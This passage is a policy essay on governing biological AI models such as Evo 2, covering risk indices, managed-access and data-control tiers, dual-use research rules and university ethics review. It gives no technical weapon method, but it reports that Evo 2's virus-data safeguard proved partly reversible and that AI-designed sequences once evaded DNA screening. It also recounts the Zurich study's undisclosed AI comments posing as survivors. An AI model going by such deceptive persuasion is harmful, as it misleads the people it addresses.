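In February 2025 the Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, released a model called Evo 2 with partners at NVIDIA, Stanford and two University of California campuses. It resembles a language model, except that it learned from DNA. It can predict whether a mutation is likely to cause disease, including mutations in BRCA1, a gene linked to breast cancer. It can also generate new DNA sequences as long as a small bacterial genome, as Brixi, Durrant and colleagues, in *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, describe. The larger version has 40 billion parameters and trained on 9.3 trillion tokens, each of them a single letter of DNA:

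6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (9.3 × 10¹²) = 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The figure is approximate because the formula suits standard language models and Evo 2 has a different architecture. The true figure would have to be 45 times higher for Evo 2 to fall under the American state laws, which start at 10²⁶ FLOP. In the EU, Evo 2 is well above the 10²³ FLOP in the Commission's rough test for a general-purpose model, but that test also requires language, image or video output, and Evo 2 produces DNA. Even if the Commission counted it as general-purpose, the developer of an open model of this size would need only a copyright policy and a summary of the training data, neither of which concerns viruses.

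President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI would have covered Evo 2. The order set a lower compute threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences, as Peppin and colleagues (2025) note. That threshold was 10²³ operations, about a twentieth of what Evo 2 used. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, a month before Evo 2's release.

No AI law required the Evo 2 team to consider biological weapons, but the team did. Before training, it removed the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes humans, other animals, plants and fungi. Brixi and colleagues then checked whether the removal had worked. They found that the model predicted the DNA of these viruses poorly, and that its scores for mutations in the proteins of human viruses did not correlate with the mutations' measured effects. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, an account of the model's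 first year, reports that in later tests the proteins the model generated for dangerous viruses were "effectively random".

Those tests cover the model as its developers released it. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports later work that found this protection partly reversible. The developers had published the weights, code and training data under an open licence, and people have downloaded the models more than 100,000 times from Hugging Face alone, so the developers cannot recall them.

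A supporter of exemptions can say that responsible scientists took a sensible precaution here without a law requiring it, and that it took little extra work because they did it before training. But the precaution left virologists who work on human diseases with a model that is nearly useless for their purposes. A supporter of capability-based duties can reply that the Evo 2 team chose the precaution, tested it and judged it good enough, and that nothing obliges the next team to do any of this.

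Researchers at Arc have since used the same family of models to design new genomes for working bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect only bacteria. They based the designs on ΦX174, a phage with 11 genes, and had to build and test each one in the lab. Arc reports that 16 of the 285 designs it tested could reproduce and stop the target bacteria from growing, without affecting unrelated strains. Doctors might one day use such phages against infections that resist antibiotics.

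A success rate of 6% is high for whole genomes written by a computer, and it makes the worry about biological models harder to dismiss as speculation. It is much weaker evidence about human viruses, because the team had left phages in the training data, ΦX174 is tiny, and skilled people with a well-equipped lab had to find the 16 working designs among 285.

### How many biological models are dangerous

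Evo 2 is one of the largest biological models, so we can't infer from it how common the problem is. The most systematic attempt to find out is the Global Risk Index, which RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published in September 2025. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) describes the method. The team divided the field into eight categories, such as protein engineering and the prediction of pathogens' properties. It found 1,131 tools, 890 by searching the literature, 196 by asking experts and 45 through targeted searches. It shortlisted 367 that might be at the frontier of their category, then chose 57 of these to cover a range of tasks, designs and misusable abilities. It assessed each of the 57 on its misusable abilities, maturity and availability, and combined the results into one score.

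RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rates 13 tools "Red", meaning that the team recommends action, and 15 "Amber", meaning that they need case-by-case follow-up. The other 29 need no immediate action. More than 60% of the Red tools, probably eight of the 13, are open source.

Of the 57 tools the team scored, 13 (23%) received a Red rating. People often shorten this to the claim that 23% of leading biological tools are high-risk, but the team picked the 57 partly for their potential for misuse, so the figure doesn't apply to biological AI in general. The 13 Red tools make up about 1% of all 1,131 tools, though the true share could be higher because the team did not score the other 1,074. A Red rating is a reason to test a tool thoroughly, which Zakaria recommends doing urgently, but it doesn't prove that someone could cause an epidemic with it.

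Another often-cited figure is that only 3% of 375 biological AI tools have any safeguards. It most likely comes from a 2025 version of Epoch AI's database. In *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage*, Villalobos and Atanasov reported that the database covered more than 360 models and that fewer than 3% had safeguards such as data filtering, risk evaluations or access controls. Epoch AI's newer count covers 1,196 models, most of them released since September 2024, and 3.2% have documented safeguards. More than half of the models with safeguards are frontier chatbots. Excluding those chatbots, the share is 1.4%, or about 17 models, including Evo 2.

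Epoch AI used a language model to extract this information from papers, and staff checked every entry that reported a safeguard. Those checks would have caught most false reports of safeguards, but not safeguards that the language model missed or that developers never wrote down. More importantly, a low percentage means little by itself. A model that predicts whether a drug molecule will dissolve needs no biosecurity safeguards, so a field of such models could have a rate of 3% and still be safe. We would need to know how many of the dangerous models lack safeguards, which neither count measures.

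The two projects do support the narrower conclusion that a few biological models deserve expert attention, that most of those are open, and that academics seldom write down that they have considered the risk. Only 2.5% of the models in Epoch AI's database have a documented risk assessment. If only a few models are dangerous, a rule based on capability could exempt almost all biologists, provided somebody can tell which models it should cover.

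### Matching access to risk

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes a way to tie duties to what a model can do. Carter and Butchello wrote it for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats. Under managed access, developers give a tool only to users whose identity and purpose they have checked, and they check more strictly for riskier tools.

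The developer first assigns her tool to one of four risk levels. Ideally biosecurity experts would help, but Carter and Butchello accept that many developers can't get or afford them, so they list ways people could misuse each of the Global Risk Index's eight categories of tool. The developer considers how far her tool could contribute to any of these misuses. She then considers three things that might raise the level: whether the tool was trained on new experimental data that nobody else has, whether it can produce working designs unlike anything in nature, and whether it works across many kinds of organism.

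Next, she decides how to release it. She can hand over the full model or keep it on a server and let people send it requests through an API, a connection between programs. With a server, she can watch for odd patterns of use, refuse requests and keep any built-in protections in place, so the framework lets her be less strict about users.

| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through a server |
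|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | General model of DNA or proteins, with no laboratory validation | Identified users with a relevant affiliation | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one virus used in gene therapy | The same, with a reason to use the tool | Identified users with a relevant affiliation |
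| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens and validated with new experiments | The same, with a specific project that requires the tool | The same, with a reason to use the tool |

Finally, she checks the users. If a user only has to be identifiable, an automated email check and proof of affiliation with an institution or relevant group are enough. A user who must also have a reason for access might show official identification or take a video call, and point to publications or conference talks. At the top level, she looks at project plans and grant documents, or calls a colleague who knows about the work. Her licence should forbid users from passing on a tool at level 3 or 4.

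The example for level 2 describes Evo 2 well as it was at release. If that is the right level, Arc should have asked for at least an institutional email address before letting anyone download the weights, but it asked for nothing. The phage experiments might raise the rating, since laboratory validation counts towards a higher level, while the missing viruses might lower it, so two careful people could easily disagree. Carter and Butchello call their guidance a starting point and say the field has no established way of assigning the levels.

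RAND plans to make this step easier with an online calculator. A developer would enter her model's characteristics and release plans, and get an estimate of the risk with suggested safeguards. RAND says the calculator will not serve as a safety certificate, but it would still help a doctoral student, who now has to work from a table in a policy paper.

Managed access costs money for as long as the tool is in use. At level 2 the work could be as little as running a registration form, though Carter and Butchello warn that even this may lapse at institutions with few resources and high staff turnover. Levels 3 and 4 need somebody to judge applications every year. In one case study, a small international organisation had built a tool for testing whether DNA suppliers can spot disguised orders. It expected to spend staff time on every user and to pay lawyers to draft the agreements. American national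 laboratories, by contrast, told Carter and Butchello that they already had the computers, lawyers and staff. Carter and Butchello therefore ask funders to provide cheap hosting and pay for shared platforms. Without that money, most small developers cannot afford levels 3 and 4.

Checking users can also be unfair, because tests of legitimacy tend to favour people at famous universities over those at new or poor institutions, particularly in the Global South. Several of the experts whom Carter and Butchello interviewed wanted flexible criteria for this reason, and one wanted a person to judge each case, which may be fairer but costs more than an automated check. Carter and Butchello also argue that hosting a model on a server can widen access, because a biologist without programming skills or a powerful computer can use a hosted tool but not a file of weights.

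Withholding a model's weights achieves little if the developer publishes everything else, because someone with the code, the training data and enough computing power can train an equivalent model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes most biological AI tools as open-weight, whereas Epoch AI found public weights for only about 23% of the models in its database. Epoch AI also found public training data for 46% and code for running the model for 58%. Many biological models are small enough to retrain cheaply, so the 23% figure is less reassuring than it looks.

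The framework rests on six case studies, 15 further interviews and a workshop. These show what developers think they could manage, but nobody has yet measured whether the framework prevents misuse. Its checks have some precedent, since companies that sell synthetic DNA already vet their customers. When an order resembles DNA from a pathogen or toxin, these companies' checks go further than the framework's do even at its highest level. Microsoft and IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation, have also set up tiered access to sensitive data and tools from a study of DNA screening published in *Science*.

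### Restricting the data

Bloomfield and colleagues would intervene earlier, before anyone trains a model. They argue that a biological model's abilities depend closely on its training data, and the Evo 2 exclusion is part of their evidence. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, also left viral proteins out of one version, which did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses. But when one developer leaves data out, the data stay available to everyone else. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore propose controls on the data, with five Biosecurity Data Levels.

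Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. Level 1 covers data from which a model could learn the general patterns of viruses that infect eukaryotes. Researchers would get it through managed access, and the provider would log downloads and look for unusual activity. Level 2 covers certain traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as the ability to cross between species, and users would need accredited identities. Level 3 covers traits such as transmissibility in viruses likely to infect humans, and somebody would have to approve each use. Level 4 covers data on changes that make a potential pandemic virus worse than its natural form, and would add advance screening.

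At levels 3 and 4, the data would stay inside a secure computing system called a *trusted research environment*. Researchers send in code to run on the data, and staff check the results before releasing them. Health researchers in England already study patient records this way through a system called OpenSAFELY. For the most hazardous data, the weights of any model trained there would also have to stay inside, so a doctoral student could do her research and write her paper but could not upload the model to Hugging Face.

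An independent Pathogen Data Board, set up by Congress, would write the rules. A scientist planning to collect pathogen data would classify the data before starting, ideally with a simple tool from the Board. A committee at her institution or in her region would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and the Board or its delegates would review the most worrying kinds of experiment. She could appeal to an independent body. The rules would apply to everyone, unlike existing federal rules on dual-use biology, which mostly apply to scientists who take government money.

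Small model developers have good reason to like this scheme, because most of them would use level 0 data and have no duties. They also would not have to work out what their finished model could do, which is the hardest part of any capability rule. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that the scheme could make open release safer, because they worry less about public models if the most dangerous data are controlled. The burden would fall on the labs that produce pathogen data. Some of those labs are small too, so under the proposal Congress would fund a secure platform that they could use for a fee.

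The controls would apply only to new data, so everything already public would stay public. They also assume that data on how viruses behave matter more than genetic sequences alone, yet Bloomfield and colleagues admit that some models predict viral fitness well from sequences alone. If larger models can predict other viral behavior the same way, the levels will need redrawing. Labs abroad could also publish data that the controls bar American labs from publishing.

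More than 100 researchers have endorsed controls on this kind of data, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins University, who co-wrote the proposal, told Axios that "legitimate researchers should have access" but that nobody should post the data where people can download it anonymously. Pannu argues for the controls as a precaution and does not claim to know when, or whether, a disaster would happen. The strength of that argument depends on how much the controls would slow research. To limit delays, the proposal includes measures such as fixed deadlines and an exception for data about a virus causing a serious outbreak.

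### Tiers for open-weight models in general

The same idea can apply outside biology. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes that developers open a model only as far as they can show is safe. Most models would stay open to everyone. A model that crossed a safety threshold but was valuable to science would go only to researchers with verified credentials, much as UK Biobank, a large British health database, vets the scientists who want its data. Others could experiment with the model in a sandbox, an isolated environment that never gives them the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous to open at all.

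Özcan and colleagues would have government AI safety institutes develop the thresholds and testing methods with experts in fields such as chemical weapons. Each company now decides for itself, so one may withhold a model as too dangerous while another publishes an equally capable one. A shared standard would remove that inconsistency among developers who followed it. Licence terms alone would not be enough, because a developer can rarely enforce them after release.

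The burden of proof is the weak point of capability-based duties for small developers. It is reasonable to ask Meta for "demonstrated safety", but a volunteer who has fine-tuned a chatbot to write like Jane Austen can't demonstrate much about chemical weapons and shouldn't have to. Özcan and colleagues avoid this problem by limiting their proposal to *advanced* AI, and they note that some of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face are about 400 times larger than others. But size, like compute, is a proxy for danger. A capability-based scheme for general-purpose models may therefore start with much the same crude filter as the laws it is supposed to improve on, and add careful testing only for the models that the filter catches.

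The NTI framework has an advantage here because a biological model's purpose and training data reveal a good deal about its risks before anyone tests it. A general chatbot has learned from a large part of the internet, so a list of its data sources doesn't reveal much about its risks.

### Objections from protein designers

Rosetta Commons is a consortium of more than 100 labs that develop software for predicting and designing proteins. In December 2024, four researchers connected with it agreed, in response to questions from the US government, that compute is a bad measure of biological risk (Curtis, Johnson and colleagues, 2024, *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI) on Safety Considerations*). One of the most effective tools for predicting the effects of mutations trains on a typical laptop in minutes, and medium-sized protein models sometimes beat much larger ones. Both facts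 support the case for looking at capability.

They then explain why capability is hard to measure. Testers can check whether a chatbot refuses dangerous requests. A protein model takes in a string of amino acids or a set of atomic coordinates, and neither shows what the user wants to do. A model that refused to predict certain structures would also be less useful for science. No single test works for all the models, because some produce shapes, some sequences and some scores. The dangerous ability is often the same as the useful one. A model that predicts how tightly a coronavirus binds to human cells could help somebody design a worse variant or a treatment. Curtis and colleagues looked for developers' assessments of their own models and found several, including one of Evo 2's predecessor, but they found no developer who had decided in advance which result would lead them to hold a model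 back.

This is a serious problem for any law that would penalise a developer for getting the answer wrong. It is less serious for the NTI framework, which considers a tool's data, purpose and range and doesn't need a universal test. Curtis and colleagues themselves suggest looking at data and intended use instead of compute, and want to evaluate only the models most likely to be dangerous. The remaining disagreement is about how confidently anyone can identify those models, and whether that judgement is good enough to justify restricting a colleague's work.

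They also object to access controls. Other scientists need the code and weights to check a result, and many advances have come from researchers who modified the internals of someone else's model, which they normally can't do when it runs on a server. A small academic group may be unable to run permanent controls, and if the law required them, the group might not release its model at all. Carter and Butchello answer that verified scientists should still be able to get the full model, including for peer review, and that funders or platforms should cover the cost. Curtis and colleagues also ask for outside support if controls prove necessary. The two sides therefore nearly agree on funding, but they differ over anonymous downloads, which the NTI framework would end for everything above level 1.

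Another objection is that a computer design for a biological weapon harms nobody until someone makes the weapon, which takes skill, equipment and materials. Curtis and colleagues would give priority to screening orders at the companies that make DNA. They are right that screening protects against designs from every model, including those already public, but it can't fully replace duties on developers. Zakaria reports that Microsoft researchers found that AI-designed sequences could get past the screening tools then in use, a discovery that led to updates. The Belfer Center at Harvard argues that the need for laboratories and trained people is still a real barrier, but that it is weakening, partly because some DNA suppliers don't screen their orders.

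Part of the 2024 response is now outdated. Curtis and colleagues judged from experience with GPT-4 that chatbots would make little difference to a determined attacker, since GPT-4 mostly repeated existing tutorials and got some of the details wrong. By February 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI agents could operate biological tools and laboratory equipment on a user's behalf. People may soon be able to use tools that once required a specialist just by describing what they want. That would raise the risk from academic tools already on the internet, even if their developers never update them.

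RAND addressed this point in an August 2026 report on AI and biological weapons. Its lead author, Steph Guerra, said most of the dangerous thresholds had "not yet been crossed", according to Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*. But Guerra was more concerned about open tools and data, including those from academia, than about drug companies' proprietary ones. In the same week, Anthropic announced that Claude had designed proteins that bind to 14 targets, a useful step in making drugs. The company does not offer these research abilities for general use in its most capable model.

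Many of the protein designers also resist controls because they don't believe the people who impose them. Rosetta Commons ran a survey for the response, and between 48 and 54 people answered each question. About half had come across at least one publication whose safety implications concerned them. They disagreed widely about whether safety ever justifies limiting access to a tool, but most did not find the justifications credible in the cases they knew about. The sample was small, and about three-quarters of the answers came from people at one conference in Copenhagen, so it is a poor guide to biologists in general. Some of this distrust comes from Google DeepMind's handling of AlphaFold 3, its model for predicting the structures of molecules. The company withheld the model's weights, and after scientists protested in an open letter, it promised to release them within six months. Some researchers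 concluded that safety had been an excuse for protecting a commercial product.

A capability rule could help separate safety measures from business decisions, as long as companies don't set their own risk levels. If an independent body rated Google's AlphaFold 3 and a university's rival model by the same criteria and published its reasons, Google could not present a business decision as a safety measure, and the university could not avoid a high rating by citing its good intentions.

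## The case for review by the researcher's own institution

Universities already have committees that can stop a colleague's experiment, whereas an independent body to rate AI models would take years to set up. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026), a draft safety policy from the main American funder of medical research, lists three "foundational pillars" of oversight in biomedicine: boards that protect human participants, committees for animal research and committees for biological hazards. Supporters of institutional review would have risky AI projects reviewed in the same way before work begins.

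Review by its own institution would relieve a small lab of much of the safety work. The doctoral student with four GPUs cannot hire a biosecurity expert, but her university probably employs virologists, lawyers and computer security staff, and a few of them could spend an hour on her plan. Their check would also be independent. Because the university would supply the means to meet her duties, those duties could depend on the risk of her project even if she couldn't meet them alone.

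Early review also makes problems easier to fix. A committee that reads the plan before training starts can ask the student to leave some data out, as the Evo 2 team did with dangerous viruses. If it first reads the finished paper, it can only ask her to discard a trained model, and that won't stop others from using it if she has already uploaded the weights.

But universities set up their present committees for other purposes, and the best known of them seldom looks at AI models.

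### What an ethics board examines

In the United States, an institutional review board (IRB) is a university committee that reviews research for risks to its human participants under a federal regulation called the Common Rule. A researcher tells the board whom she wants to study, what she will do with them, what she will tell them and how she will protect their data. The board checks that people can give informed consent, that the risks to them are low and that the study is worth whatever risk remains. She cannot collect data until the board approves, and she has to return to the board if she changes the design.

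Most model releases fall outside this process because they involve no human subjects. The Common Rule defines a human subject as a living person about whom a researcher gathers information, either by interacting with them or by using private records that identify them. A student who fine-tunes a model on published virus genomes isn't studying any such person. Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research*, report that boards such as Stanford's treat research on an algorithm as outside human-subjects research, so most AI projects never reach a board.

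Even when a project has participants, the board has to ignore its effects on everybody else. The Common Rule, as quoted on Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review* page, requires boards to disregard the "possible long-range effects" of using a study's findings. Suppose the student recruits twenty people to compare her model's answers about viruses. The board may ask how much she pays them and whether the answers could upset them, but it may not consider what a stranger could do with the model next year.

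The restriction has a sensible purpose, because almost any finding could eventually hurt somebody, and a board that could weigh every remote consequence could block any research its members disliked. A few organisations still take a wider view. Microsoft's research ethics programme, which dates from 2013, considers effects on communities as well as individuals, though Bernstein and colleagues call this rare.

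Boards have also declined to review computing studies that put ordinary people at some risk. In one project on internet censorship, researchers made the browsers of people visiting ordinary websites request pages that their governments might block, without asking the visitors first. A conference rejected the paper on ethical grounds, but the IRB confirmed in writing that it did not want to review the study.

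### Minnesota and Zurich

In August 2020, two computer scientists at the University of Minnesota sent patches under false names to the maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers. The patches appeared to fix small bugs, but some would also have opened a security hole. The researchers wanted to show that an attacker could slip flaws into open-source software this way, and they said they had warned the maintainers before anyone merged the bad code.

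The researchers did not consult the university's IRB beforehand because they did not think they were doing research on people. After other scientists complained, they asked the board, which decided that the study was not human-subjects research. That decision is defensible on a literal reading of the rule, since they were studying how a project reviews code and not the individual reviewers. But they had still deceived the people who reviewed the code and used up their time.

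The board had imposed no penalty, but the maintainers did. In April 2021, after another member of the same research group sent patches that looked faulty, senior maintainer Greg Kroah-Hartman banned contributions from the whole university and began to remove earlier ones. The department suspended the research, and the authors apologised and withdrew their paper. Kernel developers then rechecked more than 400 past contributions from the university. They found that most were sound and that none of the deliberately flawed patches had entered the kernel. The checking took far more of their time than the original deception had.

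A board at the University of Zurich did see the problem in advance. Researchers there wanted to know whether AI could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers posted more than a thousand AI-written comments without disclosing their origin. Some of the accounts they used posed as a rape survivor or a trauma counsellor. In one version of the experiment, a second model guessed a user's age, sex and politics from old posts to tailor the argument to that person.

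The ethics commission of the university's arts and social sciences faculty reviewed the plan in April 2024. It called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their method better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. The forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments. The commission's advice was not binding, and the researchers went ahead anyway. The forum's moderators say the researchers also switched to personalised arguments partway through without going back to the commission.

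When the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first defended publication, arguing that the findings were important and the risks small. The researchers later decided not to publish. The commission said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities before researchers experimented on them.

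Both projects directly affected people and neither released a model, so they were easier cases for an ethics board than the student's would be. Minnesota's board had the power to stop the study but judged it outside its remit. Zurich's board identified most of what later went wrong but could only advise. A board for model releases would need a remit that covers harm to outsiders and the power to hold a project back.

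### Dual-use review under the 2024 policy

Biologists have a review process for research that could harm outsiders. It covers dual-use research, which scientists do for good purposes but whose results could also help someone cause serious harm. The *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern*, which the White House issued on 6 May 2024, combined three older policies and took effect a year later.

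The lead scientist on a project first checked her own plans against two categories. Category 1 covered work with listed germs and toxins that might, for example, make them spread more easily or resist treatment. Category 2 covered work that might create or strengthen a pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. If her project seemed to fit either, she took it to her university's *institutional review entity*, a committee that confirmed or corrected her assessment and helped her write a plan to reduce the risk. The funding agency then decided whether the work could go ahead and on what conditions, and its parent department also reviewed Category 2 projects. Oversight continued throughout the project.

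One of the policy's principles was that oversight should be "commensurate with the identified biosafety and biosecurity risks". Most biologists would check the categories, find that neither applied and carry on. The policy is probably the closest thing in American research to the proportionate duty that people want for AI, because nearly everyone has only a short form to fill in and the committee sees only the remaining cases.

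The policy gave only voluntary guidance on computational models, in a section on research outside its scope. Scientists needed approval to make a flu virus more transmissible, but they could choose whether to seek advice before releasing a model that predicts which mutations would have that effect.

### The July 2026 replacement

The day before the 2024 policy took effect, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement and suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes a biological agent more harmful. The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), drops the list of germs and defines the research by its possible outcomes, such as greater transmissibility or resistance to vaccines, together with significant harm to society. Federal agencies may not fund research that meets this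 definition. They may fund *potential* cases only after an outside review confirms that the work does not meet it.

Under the new rules, every scientist who applies for federal life sciences money must state in writing whether her project is or might be dangerous gain-of-function research. A designated official at her institution certifies the application under penalty of law. If she thinks the project might qualify, she and the institution's review entity write a first analysis of risks and benefits. The review entity must have at least five members with relevant expertise and no stake in the work. If the agency wants to fund the project, the scientist and the review entity write a full assessment and a plan to reduce the risk. A single national review body then has 90 days, as far as practicable, to make a recommendation.

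This body may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists said there was nothing to review. Self-assessment is the weak point of any such system because a committee never sees the projects that researchers wrongly clear themselves. Random checks are a direct way to find those projects.

A scientist or university that breaks the rules or files a false statement can lose current federal funding immediately and be ineligible for life sciences money for up to five years. Award contracts will state that compliance is material to the government's decision to pay, which makes it easier to sue under the False Claims Act, a law that can triple the damages. The review entity must check a project at least once a year after it starts. A scientist who finds that her work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours.

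The policy has no single effective date. It is dated 20 July 2026, and the administration published it on 28 July. Its deadlines, counted from 20 July, are as follows.

| Date | Deadline |
|---|---|
| 18 October 2026 | Agencies set up the national review body |
| 17 November 2026 | Agencies issue guidance, and the government lists foreign "entities of concern" |
| 16 January 2027 | Universities set up review entities and name a responsible official, and new terms go into awards |

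The text's opening section allows 180 days for the guidance, but its implementation section allows 120. NIH's notice to researchers, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), uses 120. According to the notice, projects that officials flagged under the executive order stay on hold until both the guidance and the review body are in place.

The policy is also unclear about which universities need a review entity. One passage requires one only where an institution proposes or supports research with gain-of-function potential, while another requires one at every institution that receives any federal life sciences funding. The difference hardly matters for a large medical school, but a small college with one plant biologist on a federal grant might have to find five qualified reviewers even if it had no research for them to review.

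The important provision for AI is that purely computational research, including the development of models and the design of new biological agents on a computer, "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern". A lab could therefore lose its federal money for building a biological AI model with a colleague at a listed foreign institution, but not for building the same model alone. The rules apply in full once a proposal includes plans to make or modify anything designed on the computer. The White House's science office will convene a group to monitor AI in biology.

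Research that is "not prohibited" is still not entirely exempt. The policy's definition of life sciences research includes bioinformatics, so a scientist who applies for federal money to train a model on virus genomes has to check the project and sign the statement. She would most likely answer no, because the definition she checks it against concerns research *with* a biological agent and she has only data. Unless an auditor then picks her statement, nobody has to consider what happens when she uploads the weights. A computer science student who fine-tunes a general chatbot doesn't have to sign at all.

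American universities will therefore soon have committees that know about pathogens, meet regularly and can stop a project. Extending their remit to a small number of biological AI models would be much easier than creating a new review system. The White House chose to monitor the field instead. This spares thousands of harmless computational projects some paperwork, but it leaves the few dangerous ones to the judgement of the people who built them.

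### How well the committees work

There is little good evidence on how well these committees perform. The 2024 policy recommended evaluating any oversight process periodically, and it referred to "valuable insight" from a decade of earlier rules, but it gave no figures for how many dangerous projects review had caught or how many harmless ones it had delayed. The policy was in force for little more than 14 months, and the executive order's suspension overlapped with that period, so there was never a normal year to evaluate. Under the new policy, the national body must publish an annual report on its recommendations. If it also published the results of its audits, outsiders could estimate for the first time how often scientists clear projects that they should have referred.

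The available evidence concerns decisions by officials, not university committees. In 2025, agencies paused 40 projects that they suspected of being dangerous gain-of-function research, and about half were on tuberculosis, according to 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a report on a Chinese news site. It is surprising that tuberculosis made up so much of a list of pandemic threats, since it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. The report also quotes Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter control of such research, as worrying that the new policy could be either too loose or too strict in practice. If specialists can't predict how a rule about pathogens will apply after decades of argument, a university committee would have even less guidance in applying a rule about AI models that "could contribute to harm".

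### Stanford's Ethics and Society Review

Stanford has tried a different approach for AI, which began with a failed grant application. Debra Satz, a philosopher on the team, remarked in an email that IRBs were concerned with risks to human subjects, not to human society. Michael Bernstein, a computer scientist on the same application, developed the remark into a review process, as he recalls in Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *New ethics and society review addresses ethical and societal impacts*. The Ethics and Society Review (ESR) started in 2020 with grants from the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI).

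No regulation requires the ESR, so Stanford enforces it through grant funding. Bernstein told Stanford HAI that the university had "one point of leverage", the moment when researchers apply for internal funding. HAI agreed not to release a grant until the team had completed the review.

Applicants submit a statement with the scientific proposal, about a page long for a small grant. They describe the risks to society, to particular groups and to the rest of the world. They then set out principles for reducing those risks and explain how their design follows these principles. The founders added this second part because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

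HAI judges the scientific merit of the proposals and sends the ethics panel only those it wants to fund. The panel's members come from departments such as anthropology, computer science, medicine and philosophy. At least two members read each proposal, including one who knows the general field. They rate their concern from 1 to 5, write comments and meet to discuss the proposals that worry them most.

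The panel clears most proposals at this stage and sends the researchers its comments. It asks the other teams to reply, and one of the chairs handles the conversation so that the panel members stay anonymous to their colleagues. A team may have to add a safeguard, find a collaborator or explain a choice. The feedback takes one to two weeks, according to Stanford's page on the ESR. The panel then makes its recommendation, and HAI releases the money. The panel can advise against a grant, but HAI makes the final decision.

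Bernstein and colleagues describe a case in which researchers in medicine and electrical engineering wanted to detect stress in people at work. In their statement, the researchers admitted that oppressive employers or governments might use the technology for surveillance, but promised only to take privacy seriously. The panel asked for specific design features. After a meeting and a written exchange, the team promised to explain the system's privacy protections, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project. The panel accepted this. The explanations may influence other researchers, but they would do little to stop an employer who never read the papers.

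### What the evaluation found

Bernstein and colleagues evaluated the panel's first year, in which it reviewed six large grants and 35 small ones. The panel asked all six large projects and ten of the small ones for a further response, and eventually supported all 41.

They surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 small grants and got answers from 23 projects. Everyone who answered was willing to go through the review again (95% confidence interval 87% to 100%), and 58% said it had influenced the design of their project (95% confidence interval 37% to 77%). The true figure for influence on design among similar researchers could therefore be well under half or more than three-quarters. Neither interval allows for the possibility that researchers on the 12 projects that did not answer felt differently.

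"Influenced" can also mean very little. In interviews with 16 of the researchers, only four could name a specific change they had made, including one who had reorganised the whole project around privacy. Six more expected the review to shape later work, and the remaining six reported no change. In the survey, 73% thought the review had made public criticism of their project less likely, which benefits the researcher and the university but not necessarily anyone else.

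All of this evidence is self-reported, by researchers to a university that had just funded them. The study had no control group and did not measure how the researchers thought about ethics beforehand, and some had applied to the programme because it included the review. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge these problems. They also used interviewers from outside the ESR and the funding programme, which may have made it easier for researchers to answer candidly.

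The statements and the panel's comments are better evidence than the survey. Two coders, who agreed closely on a shared sample, classified the risks in both. The panel raised at least one new issue on 26 of the 35 small projects. The researchers mentioned dual use in ten statements, and the panel raised it as a new issue on eight projects. Outsiders with an hour or two evidently noticed issues that the researchers had missed or left out. It is unknown whether those issues would ever have caused harm, but it is hard to see how the researchers could have planned for risks they had not considered.

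### Lessons from five years

In a submission to the National Science Foundation (NSF), the ESR's staff and founders reported that by November 2024 it had worked with more than 250 researchers on over 160 proposals worth more than $67 million (Stanford HAI, 2024). The NSF funds much of American science outside medicine. In 2022, Congress told it to include ethical, social, safety and security considerations in its grant reviews, according to AERA (2024), an association of education researchers.

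The most common risk in HAI's projects was bias, at 80%, followed by deliberate misuse at 61% and worsening inequality at 60%. The high misuse figure is a problem for anyone who wants to use such a panel to find dangerous models, because if the panel flags three projects in five for misuse, they can't use the flag to pick out the one in a hundred that needs a biosecurity expert.

One project raised risks closer to those in frontier safety frameworks. Researchers planned a tool to predict whether new chemicals would be toxic. While filling in the statement, they realised that somebody could use it to find poisons, and they promised to publicise the proper uses and monitor the tool. The panel wanted them to do more, so they consulted federal policymakers, companies and other scientists. They concluded that existing guidance was inadequate and went back to the ESR for help, which led it to develop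 a framework for handling misuse of AI in biomedicine. The review worked well here because it made a team with a hazardous tool stop and look for experts, although the panel did not have an answer ready.

The staff also concluded that researchers without training in ethics need a good template, with sample risks and questions such as what happens if the tool fails in use. This answered a complaint from the first year, when applicants found the instructions vague and one wanted the panel to say "how big the issues really are". The staff found it more useful to ask what a tool would do in a particular hospital or school than to judge the technology in general. That approach suits a diagnostic tool better than an open-weight model, whose developer can't know where people will use it.

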